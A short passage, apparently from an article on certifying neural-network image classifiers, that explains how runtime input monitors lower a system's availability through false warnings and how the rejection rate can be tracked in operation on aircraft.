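Monitors also reduce availability. If a monitor accepted only inputs that follow Geng and colleagues' verified pattern for the digit 1, it would reject 16 per cent of the test images of that digit. At that rejection rate, a camera system running at ten frames per second would raise an average of 1.6 warnings per second. Engineers can widen the monitor's limits to reduce the warnings, but the verifier must then prove the property over a larger set of inputs.

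The rejection rate is easy to measure because counting warnings requires no labels. Developers can record it on every flight and see it rise when the weather or traffic changes, which a verified rate calculated before certification can't show. They still have to decide what the aircraft does during a warning, and show that this response is safe when used as often as warnings occur.
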